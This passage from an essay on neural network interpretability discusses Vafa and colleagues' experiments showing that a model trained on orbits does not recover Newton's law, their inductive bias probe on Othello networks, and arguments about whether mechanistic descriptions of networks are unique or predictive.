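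They then trained it further to give the force on a planet instead of its position, using the planets of our own solar system and the correct forces for 1% of the observations. Its predictions for the other observations were poor. In a larger experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained the network on the size of the force in about 10,000 solar systems and searched for a formula that matched its predictions. They repeated the search on five separate samples of systems and got five different formulas. One was

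F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁))

and three of the five did not contain the distance at all. When they gave a simpler learner the true masses and positions, the same search recovered Newton's law every time.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it used a different law for each sample. That may be too specific, because a search of this kind returns some formula for any set of predictions. Strange formulas could also mean that the predictions followed no simple law. There is no sign of Newton's law under either interpretation.

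### Testing what a network carries over to new tasks

The force experiment tests a single quantity, but Vafa and colleagues also developed a more general test, the *inductive bias probe*. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to favour some functions over others when several fit the samples. If a network has learned that a certain state describes a situation, such as the positions of all the pieces in a game, it should use that state when it learns something new from a few samples.

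In the simplest version, the researchers give every state a random label, 0 or 1. They train the network further on 100 labelled samples and record its answers for other inputs, then start again from the original network with new random labels, 100 times in all. Two quantities summarise the results:

R = P(same answer | same state)

D = 1 − P(same answer | different states)

In the board game Othello, for example, the same moves played in different orders can lead to the same board position. If the network bases its answers on the position, it will give the same answer after either order, and R will be high. A network that gave the same answer to every input would also have a high R, but its D would be zero.

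Vafa and colleagues applied the probe to networks that had learned to predict the next move in Othello or in a simpler task, in which a marker moves left and right along five positions. Every network's top choice was legal about 90% of the time in Othello and always in the simpler task. The table gives some of the results, rescaled so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. The LSTM is an older type of network that processes a sequence one step at a time.

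| Network and task | R | D |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, five positions | 0.782 | 0.921 |
| transformer, five positions | 0.483 | 0.677 |
| transformer, Othello | 0.703 | 0.624 |
| transformer without earlier training, Othello | 0.708 | 0.843 |

In Othello, the transformer that had learned to predict moves did no better than one that started from random weights, and it was worse at distinguishing different boards. This is probably because, as Vafa and colleagues found, the networks were more likely to treat two different boards alike when both allowed the same legal moves. When the researchers trained a network to reconstruct the board, it often got some pieces wrong but still produced a board with the right legal moves. The network had kept the differences that mattered for predicting moves and lost others, much as Rumelhart's network would have grouped roosters with bulls if it only had to give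 an animal's sex.

For the orbits, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities, and the labels are simple functions of that state. The network often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for very similar ones.

The probe can help predict success. Vafa and colleagues trained the Othello networks to answer new questions about the board, such as which player had more pieces. Networks that scored better on the probe also learned to answer these questions better.

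### Objections to the orbit experiment

The most serious objection is that no network could work out a planet's mass from the simulated orbits, so it is unfair to expect one to give the size of the force. A planet's acceleration depends on the sun's mass and not on its own, and the main simulation left out the planets' pull on one another. A light planet and one a thousand times heavier could therefore follow the same orbit, although the force on the heavier one would be a thousand times greater.

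Several features of the study weaken this objection. In the experiment with our solar system, Vafa and colleagues rescaled the forces in each sequence so that the largest was 1, which removes the effect of the planet's mass, and the predictions were still poor. In the larger experiment, they included two correct forces from each test system in the training data. They also trained a new network on pairs of bodies with more similar masses. Both bodies in such a pair move around a common centre, and the lighter one moves further, so their orbits contain information about the masses. The formula they recovered was F ∝ m₁/e^r, which is still far from Newton's law.

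The simpler learner received the masses and positions directly, while the network had to extract them from a long series of coordinates. The learner's success shows that there were enough samples to learn the law from the right quantities. It does not show that further training of this kind could reveal everything the network had learned. Vafa and colleagues cite a study by Lemos and colleagues in which a different type of network recovered the law of gravity from orbits. That network had Newton's laws of motion built into it, so the study supports the view that predicting orbits alone is not enough to learn the law of gravity.

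These findings are consistent with Shea's original claim, because the network was trained to predict positions and did so for new solar systems. They do count against the more ambitious inference that the network applies Newton's law. Both "applies Newton's law" and "continues orbits of the kind found in training" describe its correct answers on the original task, but only the second would have led anyone to expect the failure with forces.

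### Descriptions that fit and still mislead

Examining the network's interior doesn't entirely remove this problem. Researchers often simplify a network to understand it, for example by keeping only the directions in which its activations vary most. In 2023 Friedman and colleagues showed that a simplified version can match the original network on familiar data but behave differently on new data.

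For example, suppose an output unit receives the total 3u + 2v, where u and v are the activations along two directions. In the familiar data, v is always close to zero, so a researcher drops it and describes the unit by 3u, which fits nearly perfectly. For a new input with u = 1 and v = −2, this description gives 3, but the network's total is −1, so the description predicts the opposite answer. The familiar data could not have revealed the error, because v was always close to zero there. Nanda and colleagues avoided this problem in their network for addition only because they could check every possible input.

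More than one description can also fit every possible input. Méloux and colleagues argued in 2025 that several mechanisms can fit the same network. For example, a network that answers 1 if exactly one of its two inputs, a and b, is on might check whether at least one input is on and whether both are, and answer 1 if only the first is true. Or it might check for "a without b" and "b without a", and answer 1 if either holds. The two mechanisms give the same answers for all four input combinations, but differ if something disturbs an intermediate step. If the signal for "both" fails, the first mechanism wrongly answers 1 when both inputs are on. If the signal for "a without b" fails, the second wrongly answers 0 when only a is on.

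Swapping activations between inputs, as Huang and colleagues did, can in principle tell two such mechanisms apart. But the test depends on how researchers map the steps of a description to activations. Sutter and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that if researchers can use any mapping, they can find almost any algorithm in almost any network. For example, if a layer produces different activations for every input, a long enough list could assign each pattern of activation the value that some algorithm would compute for that input, even if the network doesn't compute that value itself.

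One remedy is to allow only simple mappings, as Huang and colleagues' procedure does by allowing only linear ones. They acknowledge that language models don't represent everything linearly, so this restriction could hide a real mechanism. The result can also depend on how a researcher words the description. Vafa and colleagues mention research on Othello networks in which linear classifiers gave different results depending on whether the board was described in the standard way or reversed according to whose turn it was, even though both descriptions contain the same information. The inductive bias probe avoids this difficulty because it relies only on whether two inputs have the same state, but it can test only states that someone has already proposed.

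### Choosing between descriptions

Some philosophers of the field think there is a fact about which description is right. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) call a description behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the network's activations, layer by layer. They hold that each network has a single ideal explanation in terms of its learned internal structure, and that researchers can approach it.

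This rules out descriptions that match only the outputs, such as Newton's law for the orbit network. It is less helpful against Sutter and colleagues' argument, because comparing a step of the description with a layer's activations again requires a mapping between them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also conjecture, rather than show, that people can understand the algorithms networks use to generalise. If people can't do so for some network, its ideal explanation may exist but not help anyone make predictions.

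Whether the description is unique may not matter for prediction. The two mechanisms for "exactly one" give the same predictions unless an intermediate step fails, and so do the Clock and the Pizza in an undamaged network. If descriptions disagree about some new inputs, researchers can test them on those inputs. Huang and colleagues suggest using predictive success as a separate criterion. If two sets of directions do equally well in activation swaps, researchers should prefer the set that better predicts which answers are correct.

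Huang and colleagues found that directions that did better in the swaps generally predicted correctness better too. But some directions in early layers strongly affected the answer and still predicted correctness poorly, so swaps alone are not enough. They think the model computes these early results easily whether or not its final answer is right. For instance, a model might always register the two bounds of a price range and go wrong only when it compares the price with them.

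The value of such predictions also depends on when researchers make them. Huang and colleagues chose their methods' settings using familiar data, so the correct answers to the changed inputs could not influence those settings. However, they selected changes that were known to lower the model's accuracy, and half of the answers in each test set were wrong. In a stricter test, researchers would first settle on a description of the mechanism, other people would then choose the new inputs, and the researchers would record a forecast for each kind of change before anyone ran the model. For the price task, they would have to forecast how much a new currency sign or a spelling mistake would lower accuracy. Describing the mechanism as a comparison of a price with two bounds is not enough to predict this.
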